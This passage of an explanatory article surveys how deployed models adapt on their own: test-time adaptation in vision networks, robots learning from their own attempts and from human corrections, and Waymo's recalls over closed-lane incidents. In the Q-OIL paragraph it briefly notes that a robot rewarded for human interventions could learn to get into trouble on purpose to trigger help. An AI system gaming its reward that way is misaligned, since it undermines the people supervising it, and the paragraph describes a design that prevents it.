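For one network that TENT had adapted to CIFAR-10-C, the calibration error was 6.4% with this method and 22.7% with a fixed correction learned before deployment. The method doesn't change the model's answers, though, so it can't improve the accuracy of a model that now misclassifies images.

A model can reach the lowest possible entropy, zero, by answering "road" with complete certainty for every image. Researchers call it collapse when an adapting model predicts only a few classes whatever the input. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one safeguard that lowers the entropy of each prediction but raises the entropy of the batch's average prediction, so the answers stay varied. This suits a batch with many kinds of objects, but on a motorway, where nearly every object is a car, it could push the model towards wrong answers.

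### How the representation drifts

Entropy minimisation can work even when the model starts out wrong on every image, so self-reinforcing errors don't fully explain what it does. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) adapted a network to noisy photographs, and its accuracy on others it had not adapted to rose by 12.4 points. When they repeated the experiment without the images that the network had originally classified correctly, about 45% of the total, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points.

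They attribute this to changes in the network's representations. At first, adaptation pulls the representations of similar images into tighter groups, which stay close to those of training images of the same class. The last stage of the network, which TENT leaves unchanged, can then classify more images correctly. After many more updates, the groups are still tight but have moved away from the training representations, and accuracy falls.

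The groups became more distinct in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so distinct groups and confident answers aren't evidence that adaptation is still helping. Distance from the training representations is a better guide, since its correlation with accuracy was −0.79 during the decline. But measuring this distance requires training data, which a deployed system often doesn't have.

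Early drift in a model's representations can be useful. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that TENT moved representations of noisy images away from those of clean images, but closer to those that training on the correct labels would have produced. The danger is that the representations could drift too far, because minimizing entropy does not keep them within the range that the model's last stage learned to interpret from human labels.

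### Short runs and long runs

Studies of long runs seem to disagree about whether TENT collapses. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of collapse when they ran it for 256 batches without restoring the original parameters, cycling through six severe corruptions. TENT classified 74.4% of images correctly the first time it was run on one type of noise and 76.4% the second time, after 160 batches of other corruptions.

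The increase may partly reflect repeated images. The statistics-only method has no memory and scored exactly 72.46% both times, which suggests that the images were the same. If so, TENT had already adapted to them by the second time.

Other researchers found severe declines. In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) ran TENT once through all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and of CIFAR-100-C, a similar benchmark with 100 classes. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 20 times. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built CCC, a much longer benchmark in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

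| Stream | Images | Classes | No adaptation | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, once (Wang, Fink and colleagues) | 150,000 | 10 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10-C, 20 times (Sójka and colleagues) | 3 million | 10 | 56.5 | 79.1 | 20.1 |
| CIFAR-100-C, once (Wang, Fink and colleagues) | 150,000 | 100 | 53.6 | 64.6 | 39.1 |
| CCC, medium difficulty (Press, Schneider and colleagues) | 7.5 million | 1,000 | 17.3 | 27.9 | 1.4 |

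The length of the stream accounts for much of the disagreement. Guha Majumdar and Saha's network also scored 56.5% without adaptation at the highest severity, so all three CIFAR-10-C studies probably started from the same model. TENT was stable over 256 batches, had lost its advantage over new statistics by the end of one full pass, and did far worse than no adaptation over 20 passes. Even at 200 images per batch, 256 batches contain only about 51,000 images. A run of CCC takes about 117,000 updates. Batch sizes and other settings may differ between the studies, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

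The difficulty of the task also matters. On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, TENT failed within a single pass and was right on fewer than 10% of images by the last corruption. This test also used a different network, so the number of classes may not be the only reason. *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) reports the same pattern, with TENT's error rising from 37.5% on the first corruption to 96.9% on the last.

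Class order is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, because TENT failed even on CCC, where classes were equally common. But it could matter on the road, where a camera may film almost nothing but cars for an hour. Sójka and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10-C by class to varying degrees and found that stronger sorting reduced the accuracy of the methods they tested. Guha Majumdar and Saha did not vary the class order, and they say they did not test longer streams or abrupt switches between corruptions.

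### Returning to the trained parameters

In 2023, Press, Schneider and colleagues got the best results with the simplest remedy, which was to restore the original parameters after every 1,000 updates and discard all earlier adaptation. This reached 38.9% accuracy on medium CCC, compared with 35.4% for EATA, the best of the earlier methods, most of which did worse than the unadapted model. Resetting works because the model adapts quickly. The underlying method peaked after about 200 updates, so each restart wasted little time.

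The same experiments show that the penalty for moving away from the trained parameters was protecting EATA. Without the penalty, its accuracy on medium CCC was 1.1%, even though it still filtered out doubtful images.

A fixed schedule takes no account of whether the model is in trouble. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that about 40% of these full resets did harm on the hardest CCC streams. Accuracy then fell by 11.6 points on average, and the model needed 214 batches to recover. Their own method chooses when and where to reset:

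1. For each batch, it averages the model's raw class scores, converts the average into probabilities and measures how concentrated these are on a few classes.
2. It compares this concentration with a running average of earlier values. If the new value is higher, it triggers a reset.
3. The larger the excess, the more layers it restores. It starts with those nearest the output, where damage from wrong answers tends to appear first.
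4. Between resets, a penalty pulls important parameters towards averages from earlier adaptation, so that useful adjustments aren't lost.

Lim and colleagues applied both kinds of reset to ETA, which is EATA without the penalty, and to ROID, a stronger method that keeps mixing the original parameters into the adapted ones. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the three levels of CCC.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
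|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| ETA, full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA, resets when and where needed | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, resets when and where needed | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

The new resets add two or three points on the easy and medium streams and about seven on the hard ones. When Lim and colleagues varied the length of each corruption at random, periodic resets no longer helped ROID on a hard stream, but their method still raised ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 21.6%.

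The method's settings were chosen on a small held-out part of the hard level, where the gains are largest, and an operator without labels couldn't do the same for unknown conditions. The method also takes 60% more computing time per batch than ROID with periodic resets. Even 22.2% is a poor result for most uses. A vision transformer, a different type of network, scored 54.9%, 41.7% and 14.8% on the three levels without any adaptation. Choosing a better network before launch can therefore achieve about as much as the best adaptation of a weaker one, except on the hardest images.

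Sójka and colleagues keep the link to the original model in another way, by freezing the teacher, the network from which the adapting network (the student) learns. In many methods, the teacher's parameters follow the student's as a slow average, keeping 99.9% of their old values at each update. The original parameters still have a weight of 37% in that average after 1,000 updates, but less than 0.01% after 10,000, so the teacher eventually absorbs the student's errors.

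They also measured the share of images that the original model got right and the adapted one gets wrong, which is close to a measure of lost expert knowledge. This share rose in most experiments with a moving teacher but stayed level with a frozen one. However, a frozen teacher can also limit useful adaptation. In one long test with 1,000 classes, it lowered the accuracy of a method called CoTTA from 52.8% to 35.4%. Averaged over their five long benchmarks with batches of 64, the simple periodic resets from 2023 scored 53.3%, better than any method with a frozen teacher.

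All these remedies use the parameters learned from human labels as a reference, so an adapting system needs to store a copy of them. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, this doubled the number of parameters in memory, from 25.5 to 51.1 million. Methods that change only scales and shifts would need to store only the original values of those, about 53,000 numbers.

A full reset returns the system to a state that engineers could test before launch. A partial reset leaves an untested mixture of trained and adapted layers, which makes the system harder to verify. Neither reset helps if the stored knowledge is outdated, as with the bus lane. Lowering the entropy only makes the controller more certain of the old rule.

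### Real roads and sensors

Most of this evidence comes from photographs with artificial noise, and real changes can have different effects. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that TENT didn't improve results on two new sets of photographs, which other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure used for the original sets. The unadapted models made more errors on the new sets than on the original ones, so the inputs had changed, but in a way that TENT couldn't correct.

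Wang, Fink and colleagues tested adaptation on real driving images. They started with a network trained on labelled street scenes in clear weather to assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The network then went through a sequence of 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow ten times. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and correct regions overlap, as a percentage of the total area the two regions cover together. These scores are then averaged over classes.

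| Method | Fog, first and last round | Night, first and last round | Rain, first and last round | Snow, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1, 69.1 | 40.3, 40.3 | 59.7, 59.7 | 57.8, 57.8 |
| TENT | 69.0, 61.8 | 40.2, 29.8 | 60.1, 51.9 | 57.3, 47.8 |
| CoTTA | 70.9, 70.8 | 41.2, 41.0 | 62.4, 62.8 | 59.7, 59.7 |

TENT hardly helped in the first round and scored about 7 to 11 points below the unadapted network in the last. It may have been at a disadvantage because it was designed for a type of normalisation layer that this network barely uses. In a car, the decline would be easy to miss because the score falls by only about a point per round and the drop doesn't show in the model's confidence.

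CoTTA, the method developed by Wang, Fink and colleagues, uses a teacher model that changes slowly and resets a random 1% of the parameters to their trained values at each update. At that rate, more than 99% of the parameters are reset at least once in 500 updates. In the driving test, CoTTA stayed stable over all ten rounds, but its average score was only 1.9 points above that of the frozen network, whereas on CIFAR-10-C it had reduced the error rate by 27 points. The driving test reused the same 1,600 images in each round, so it shows less about long-term use than 16,000 new images would. On the easy CCC streams, where Press, Schneider and colleagues reset only 0.1% of the parameters at a time, CoTTA's accuracy fell to 14.9%, less than half that of the unadapted model.

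Some sensor systems can adapt using their own later readings, which supply the right answers, instead of relying on the model's confidence. *Learning with Calibration* (2025) applies this approach to forecasting for networks of sensors. If a model predicts traffic at a junction an hour ahead, the sensor there later measures the true value, and the software can use the error to adapt. If a model mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian in camera footage, recording more frames doesn't supply the right answer.

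## Improving a robot from its own runs and from human corrections

After a robot arm folds a shirt, someone can check the fold. A working robot can therefore learn from its results, which a vision model adapting to unlabelled frames cannot do. The robot can use recordings of its own attempts, a signal marking which attempts succeeded, and interventions, in which a person temporarily takes over to correct it. People supply much of this, including part of what engineers call autonomous data.

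### Who supplies the signals

The robot records its own attempts, but someone or something has to put the objects back before the next one. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this reset for an arm that hangs an oven mitt on a hook. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so they attached a string that the robot could use to pull it back. They warn that a person has to keep watching even if the reset fails only 1% of the time.

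The success signal can come from a person who judges each attempt, a hand-written rule, or a classifier trained on people's judgements. A simple colour check was enough for the mitt. For folding a sock, rules based on shape and area were unreliable, so the team trained a classifier on 200 demonstrations and 700 attempts they had labelled by hand. The classifier still misjudged 10% to 20% of held-out cases.

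Such errors do the most harm when the robot often fails. Suppose the classifier is wrong 15% of the time, whether or not the attempt succeeded, and the robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts. On average, the classifier labels 25.5 of the 30 successes and 10.5 of the 70 failures as successes, so 29% of the attempts added to the training data are failures. If the robot succeeded 90 times, that share would be about 2%.

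Practice can also change the objects a robot handles. Over several hundred attempts in one day, an unchanged policy became much worse at hanging the mitt, then recovered after the mitt was left alone for several hours. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that constant handling had deformed it. Someone looking only at the success rate might have concluded that the robot had lost a skill.

An intervention always comes from a person, who in many systems must also notice that the robot needs help.

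### How RECAP learns from good and bad attempts

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published RECAP, a method that uses all these signals. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how they used it to train π\*0.6, a model that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction into commands for two robot arms. It works as follows:

1. **Learn from demonstrations.** The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, then on demonstrations of the task it will perform.
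2. **Run the robot.** The robot attempts the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
3. **Train a value function.** A separate network learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete.
4. **Label the actions.** Software uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than a threshold.
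5. **Retrain the policy.** The model trains on all the task's data, good and bad, with the label as an extra input.

The team can repeat steps 2 to 5. In operation, the model always receives the label "positive" so that it acts as it did in the better parts of its training data.

The value function learns from a simple score. Each step counts −1, a successful finish adds nothing, and a failure adds a large penalty. If the robot is 1,000 steps from success, the value is −1,000. The label depends on the action's advantage:

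*A* = (score over the next *N* steps) + *V*(*o*<sub>t+N</sub>) − *V*(*o*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *o*<sub>t</sub> is what the robot observes at step *t*, *V* is the value function's prediction, and *N* is 50 when the model trains on the robot's own attempts. Suppose the prediction is −1,000 now and −900 after 50 steps. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, which is positive because the robot progressed faster than expected. If the robot fumbles and the prediction reaches only −980, the advantage is −30.

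A value function can help trace a failure to an earlier mistake. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), an article on the company's website, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's handled coffee filter at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. If the value function's prediction drops at the bad grasp, the grasp gets a negative label even though the failure comes later.

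For most tasks, the team set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in new attempts counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10% because the policy trained on demonstrations usually succeeded but was slow.

Keeping the bad actions seems to help. When the team trained the robot on the same T-shirt data with advantage-weighted regression, which gives poor actions little weight, it succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also did much worse than RECAP.

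Human corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts always correct the robot well, an assumption that later studies call into question.

### What RECAP gained, and from which data

The table compares the final models with a version of π\*0.6 trained on demonstrations of the same task that had not yet learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

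| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
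| Cardboard boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

Amin and colleagues also report that robots made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, without interruptions. Physical Intelligence says the espresso run lasted from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18 hours. It also says a robot assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the robots could keep working, but the success rates come from separate trials.

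The task with T-shirts and shorts gives the clearest evidence of what the robot learned from its own attempts, because nobody intervened in them. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. But people still judged the attempts and reset the scene, so the robot was learning from human judgments of its own actions.

The largest gains came on espresso and varied laundry, where the training data also included hundreds of attempts with corrections. The team did not report a version trained without them, so the share of the gain that came from corrections is unknown.

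In another test, the robot had to fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this in the main text to learning without any interventions, but their appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, alongside about 1,000 without. Unless the team left the corrections out of training, the result doesn't show what the robot could learn from its own attempts alone.

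Physical Intelligence thinks corrections fix obvious mistakes, while practice improves speed and fine detail. The T-shirt result fits this, since an operator can fix a bad fold but can hardly show a robot how to be slightly faster throughout. Still, no version in the comparison got extra demonstrations instead of new attempts, so the experiments don't show whether practice was the best use of people's time.

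### Why a robot's own successes may teach it little

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Luo, Bai and colleagues, warns that adding data a robot collects on its own often brings modest gains that level off and can even reverse. It cites a study by Mirchandani and colleagues, first released in November 2024, that compared the robot's own data with extra demonstrations.

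That study covered two real tasks and five simulated ones, and included more than 10,000 real-world test runs and over 100 hours of autonomous data collection. The team trained a policy on a few human demonstrations, let it run, kept only its successful attempts, and trained a new policy on an equal mix of human and robot data. For hanging a roll of tape on a hook, they started with 20 or 50 demonstrations and added as many as 320 successful attempts.

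Training on the robot's own data improved success by about 10% to 20% on average, and the benefit usually levelled off as the data grew. In a few cases, including fitting a square nut onto a peg, success fell slightly. Repeating the procedure for two to four rounds mostly led to a plateau, and on the square nut task it made the policy worse. A few extra human demonstrations repeatedly helped more than up to ten times as much of the robot's own data.

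Keeping only successful runs favours what the robot can already do. Suppose the robot makes 50 attempts with a cup on the left and 50 with it on the right, and succeeds 90% of the time on the left but 10% on the right. Of its 50 successes, 45 show the cup on the left, so the new data contain only five examples from the side where the robot needs help.

Mirchandani and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance by asking people for demonstrations that began near the starting positions of failed attempts. In the example, nine in ten of these would have the cup on the right. In the square nut and tape tasks, such demonstrations helped more than the same number from random starting positions. The robot's own successes from the difficult positions were no more useful than its ordinary successes. People demonstrated the whole task, so this experiment doesn't show how well they could rescue an attempt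 already going wrong.

The results conflict with RECAP less than they seem to. Mirchandani and colleagues measured success, while RECAP's clearest gain without corrections was in speed. They also trained each policy from scratch on a single task and acknowledge that large-scale pre-training might change the outcome. RECAP's use of failures as well as successes may not explain the difference, because Mirchandani and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on both and still did better by adding a few demonstrations.

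More recent work suggests that a robot can benefit more from its own data if software selects the data carefully and checks each update. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system in which a language model plans the task and chooses between a learned policy and scripted motions. One AI judge examines the code and logs, and another examines video frames. A sequence of actions enters the training data only if both accept it. The system can keep a good grasp in the training data even if the robot later drops the object.

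Robo-COP automatically determines when to retrain the policy and adopts a new version only after a trial period. On ten simulated tasks, it succeeded in 73.8% of test runs, compared with 64.8% for the same system with a frozen policy. A version that retrained every 30 attempts and adopted every update reached 65.8%, so choosing when to train and rejecting bad updates accounted for most of the gain. On three real tasks, the success rate rose from 38.3% to 50.0%.

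No person labelled these attempts, but some of the data drew on human knowledge. The scripted motions could give the policy examples of actions it did not yet perform well, whereas Mirchandani and colleagues' robots mostly repeated their own behaviour. Each simulated result comes from one learning run per task, so another run might give a different gain.

### Corrections of mixed quality

As in DAgger, human corrections can supply what the robot's own data lack, but how much they help depends on when people intervene and how good their corrections are.

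Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, assumed that both were informative. In their system, Sirius, an operator watches the robot constantly and takes over when it seems about to fail. Training then weights each recorded action by its category:

*w* = (desired share of the category) / (actual share of the category)

Sirius gives each intervention a weight of 10 if interventions make up 5% of the data and the designers want them to count for 50%. It gives a low weight to actions just before an intervention, because the operator presumably saw something wrong. On real robots, Sirius improved success by 27% over the best earlier methods.

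In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied how people intervene by having eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. Participants tended to step in after the robot had made no progress for a while, and the quality of its latest action was a poor predictor of when they would. The mistake that stalled the robot may therefore have happened well before the actions that Sirius discounts.

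The participants' corrections were also worse, on average, than human demonstrations or the actions of a trained reference policy. Sometimes a person preferred another strategy, such as gripping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grip it from the right. A policy that copies both strategies could hesitate between them.

Q-OIL, the team's method, treats corrections as suggestions. It adds a bonus to the value of the actions people take during an intervention, so the robot explores similar actions, while the task's reward determines what works. An ordinary value function would also pass some of that bonus back to the actions that led to the intervention, and the robot could learn to get into trouble so that a person would step in. To avoid this, Q-OIL uses a separate value function, which leaves out the bonus, to judge what happens next. In simulation and on real robots,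 its success was 10% to 50% higher than that of competing methods.

The problem is worse on a humanoid robot with many joints. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system in which an operator wears a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset and must match the robot's pose before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand at first. A policy trained to copy the corrections directly did worse than one trained only on demonstrations, both at wiping a whiteboard and at putting bread into a toaster.

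The researchers therefore separate the period in which the operator adjusts to the robot from the recovery that follows. They place a penalty at the end of the adjustment period so that the value function assigns low values to the actions leading up to it. They also make the function's predictions more optimistic. Suppose half the recorded recoveries from some position score −100 and the other half −500. An ordinary value function predicts the average, −300. If predicting too low counts nine times as much as predicting too high, the function instead predicts −140, so a clumsy recovery is rated as poor compared with what was possible.

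Over three rounds of attempts and interventions, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. The method's average success rate was also higher than that of the researchers' version of RECAP. So corrections of mixed quality can still be useful, but an algorithm that treats every human action as expert knowledge may also teach the robot the operator's hesitation.

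### Fewer interventions and greater autonomy

If learning works, people should have to intervene less often. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets operators look after several robots and calls them only when one seems to be failing. Its detector compares the network's representations during the current run with those from expert demonstrations. If even the closest demonstration is too different, the robot requests help. It then retraces its movements to an earlier position while a person restores the scene.

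On four real tasks, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. Its success rate rose by 25.9%, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. But ARMADA needed more interventions in the first round, partly because of the rewinding, so its rate had more room to drop. A hypothetical system that goes from 40% to 16.7% improves by 23.3 points but still needs more help than one that goes from 20% to 11.2%.

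Interventions can also become rarer because the operator misses more failures. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 100 tasks every week. The operator steps in nine times in the first week but only five times in the second, because they are tired or trust the robot more. The intervention rate falls from 9% to 5% even though the robot has not improved.

An automatic detector can have the same effect. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95%, but in one comparison their detector caught only 78% of failures at hanging a mug. If operators intervene only after an alarm, the 22% of failures it missed don't add to the intervention rate. The detector also raised alarms during some slow but successful attempts, so a less sensitive setting would reduce interventions without changing the robot's skill.

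The intervention rate also leaves out the work of watching the robot. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TIDE, a system that updates a robot's policy during the working session. TIDE records whether each action came from the person or the policy and gives this label to the model during training. After every five successful attempts, it produces a new version of the policy, which the robot adopts before its next attempt. The process takes less than an hour per task.

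In one session, the robot practised inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder. People controlled it for about 48 seconds of the 21.6 minutes recorded (3.69%). Someone still had to supervise the entire session and confirm each success. The share of human control fell during the session, but Gu and colleagues caution that this does not measure autonomy.

They measured autonomy separately, in 20 runs per task with no human takeover. TIDE made more progress on all four tasks than a policy trained on an equal amount of new demonstrations. However, it did about as well as a version that collected data with a fixed policy and trained afterwards. The two fully completed the same number of runs on one task and differed by one or two runs out of 20 on the others. Updating during the session made improvements available sooner, but there is little evidence that it made the final policy better.

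TIDE also includes a rare comparison between learning from corrections alone and learning from both corrections and the robot's own actions. On the screwdriver task, which had two intermediate goals in each of 20 runs, the full method achieved 32 of the 40 goals (80.0%), compared with 27 (67.5%) when the new data included only human actions. The robot's own actions may have helped, but a difference of five goals on one task is weak evidence.

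Company figures are even harder to interpret. Physical Intelligence reports that robots at its partner Ultra packed customer orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, using π0.6, the base model for π\*0.6. If that is a share of an eight-hour shift, people controlled the robots for about 17 minutes. We can't tell from the percentage what would have happened without them, because one missed intervention could spoil a single parcel or stop the line for the rest of the day.

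### Replaying old data

A robot that trains only on recent attempts may forget what earlier demonstrations taught it. Luo and colleagues describe replay, which means mixing stored data from earlier training with the new data, as a common protection. The training loss is then

*L* = (1 − ρ) · *L*<sub>new</sub> + ρ · *L*<sub>old</sub>

where ρ is the share of old data. Suppose an update would lower the loss on new data by 0.10 but raise it on old data by 0.30. With ρ = 1/6, the share that TIDE uses, the total still falls by 0.03, so training favours the update despite the harm to the old skill. With ρ = 1/2, the total rises by 0.10, and training moves away from the update.

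Replay protects only skills that the stored data cover. TIDE's old data are demonstrations of the same task, so they don't protect the robot's ability to do other tasks. Gu and colleagues did not test long-term retention. RECAP keeps all the demonstrations and attempts for a task, but starts each round from the general pre-trained model instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift, much as periodic resets help vision models that adapt themselves.

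A robot may not need to store everything it records. Liu and colleagues found that Sirius performed as well or better with only 15% of the full memory. A robot that works all day records many nearly identical movements, which can crowd out the few recordings that show how to handle a difficult situation.

Robo-COP adds a direct test for lost skills. Before adopting a new policy, it compares the new policy with the current one on skills that earlier updates improved, and rejects the new policy if any of those skills gets clearly worse. But it checks only skills that the robot used often enough during the trial period, so a policy that can no longer deal with a rare emergency could still pass.

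Old data can also preserve behaviour that should change. A controller trained on recordings from before the bus-lane law would keep learning to use the lane until someone removed or relabelled those recordings.

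## Driverless taxis as a test at full scale

The robots in the previous section practised a few at a time, with someone nearby to take over. Alphabet's Waymo runs thousands of taxis with nobody at the wheel. In November 2026 it issued two recalls on the same day, each covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo fixes the taxis in such a recall with a software update rather than a garage visit, but it has to tell the regulator what went wrong. Its filings are a public record of how a large driverless system fails.

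### More than imitation

Waymo's cars rely on more than copying human drivers. When the company recalled 672 vehicles in 2024, its filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, defined the faulty product as driving software from before 29 May and a map from before 4 June (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). The map therefore gets its own updates and can be wrong when the software is right. Engineers also deliberately design some of the cars' behaviour, including features that stop a car from holding up "priority vehicles" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). People also decide on which roads and in what weather the cars may drive.

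These filings describe what the cars did wrong. They don't distinguish between what the software learned from human driving and what it learned in simulation, so they can't show how much the cars gained from experts' signals. The fleet does show how well a whole system, partly learned and partly designed, performs without a human driver.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by the time of a school-bus recall in late 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The company compares crashes on its rider-only miles, those without a human driver, with crashes of human-driven vehicles. By its calculation, the fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Each reduction is

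1 − (crashes per mile in the fleet) / (crashes per mile for human drivers)

An 82% reduction means that the fleet has 18 injury crashes over a distance in which people would have 100.

The human crash rate used as a benchmark has to come from similar roads. Suppose people have 4 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 on freeways. For a fleet that drives half its miles on each, the fair benchmark is 2.5, and the street rate of 4 is 1.6 times that. Waymo describes its benchmarks as statistically comparable, but even with an error of that size, an 82% reduction would still be 71%.

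A car whose steering errors grew as fast as those of the kart controller described earlier could not build up such a record. Compounding error is evidently under control in ordinary traffic, though the crash rates can't show whether demonstrations, simulation or hand-written safeguards are responsible.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. In spring and autumn 2026, Waymo recorded 24 cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes or construction zones. Some of these zones had workers in them. None of the 24 cases led to a collision, but if they were independent, that is still compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% each time.

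In January a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (Geo News, 2026). Two federal agencies are investigating.

### Closed lanes, before and after the fix

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The company's June recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), reports that the first failures were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Transport Topics' *Waymo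 Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* confirms that nobody was hurt in any of the 13 cases.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

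The problem came back in the autumn. According to Rivers, the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one early November case, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame.

A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, who wrote the piece, had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police cars. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

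California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from operating driverless cars on freeways from 11 November. A spokesperson told KQED that these incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrections that followed the May events (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo also suspended freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, saying it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rides on other roads continue in 15 metropolitan areas.

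Waymo filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November without a finished remedy. For now, the cars stay off freeways, which keeps them out of closed freeway lanes. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### What the second recall says about updates

The June update did not make the cars reliable, but it may still have helped. The recall counts are similar, with 13 cases in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. They are hard to compare because the later recall covers 16% more vehicles, the two recalls define the fault slightly differently, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the first period. The number of closures the cars passed correctly is also missing, so the error rate can't be calculated. If the cars entered 10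 of 1,000 closures before an update and 10 of 2,000 after it, the update halved the error rate while the number of incidents stayed the same.

The cars' errors aren't independent, because the cars run the same software. If each car independently misread one closure in 1,000, three in a row would misread the same closure about once in a billion times, yet three entered the one near Burlingame. A layout that confuses one car will probably confuse the next, whereas a human driver might notice what the previous driver missed. An advantage of shared software is that one correction can reach the whole fleet in two weeks.

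Closures also vary widely. The Phoenix cars drove past closure signs at ramps, while the Bay Area cars passed between cones beside an open lane. An update based on those cases can work on every recording of them and still fail on a new arrangement of cones. DAgger addresses this problem by collecting the situations a learner gets into, but on a freeway each new example may put a road worker at risk.

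Weeks without an incident after an update are weak evidence that it worked. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need them to encounter about 3,000 in a row without entering any, and the closures would have to be varied enough to count as separate tests. Waymo could stage some of them on a test track.

### A school-bus fix under investigation

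Waymo had already had trouble with a fix for another behaviour. Its cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights but sometimes drove on illegally before the lights went off. The cause was a feature meant to make the cars considerate. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then move it out of the way.

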